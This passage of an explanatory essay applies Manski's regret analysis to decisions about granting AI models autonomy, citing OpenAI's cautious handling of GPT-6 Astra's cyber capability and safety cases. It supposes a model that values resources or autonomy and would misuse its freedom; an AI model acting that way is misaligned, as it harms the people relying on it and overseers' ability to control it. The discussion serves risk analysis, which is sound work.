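Some developers already base decisions on what their evidence cannot rule out. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the critical level of cyber capability in its safety rules. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI acted on the upper end of the range before it had shown that Astra was that dangerous. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

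This was a judgement about Astra's capability, meaning what it could do if it or a user tried, not about whether it values resources or autonomy. A model could be excellent at breaking into computers and have no inclination to do so unless a user asks.

Evidence about valuations affects p, the probability that the developer's model would misuse its freedom. Evidence about capability affects the loss of 9, which is the damage the model could do. If she could show that the model was too weak, or her controls too strong, for the loss to exceed 1, then granting autonomy would be worthwhile in expectation at any p below 50%. She may find this easier than lowering p, because it doesn't require knowing the model's valuations.

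In September 2026 OpenAI also published a paper on safety cases. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to rule out unacceptable outcomes instead of waiting for someone to demonstrate them. For a claim such as "the real take-up rate is below 5%", she would have to list and defend every assumption that brings the upper end of the range below 5%. A reader could then see which assumption lowers it the most. But a safety case can also suffer from incredible certitude if its author simply asserts that models behave in real use as they do in tests.

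Manski sees no intrinsic reason to put the burden of proof on an innovation, because wrongly rejecting a good one is also an error. He would compare the sizes of the possible losses. Medical researchers usually design trials with a 5% chance of approving a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is better. Manski objects that the theory of hypothesis testing doesn't justify these figures, and that they don't depend on how much harm each error does.

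He measures the regret of a testing procedure as the probability of a wrong decision times the resulting loss. In the autonomy example, a procedure with a 5% chance of approving a harmful model has a regret of 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, if the model is harmful. If the model is benign, a 20% chance of rejecting it gives a regret of 0.2. To make the two equal without rejecting more benign models, the developer would have to reduce the chance of approving a harmful one to about 2.2%, or to about 0.002% if the loss were 9,000 instead of 9.
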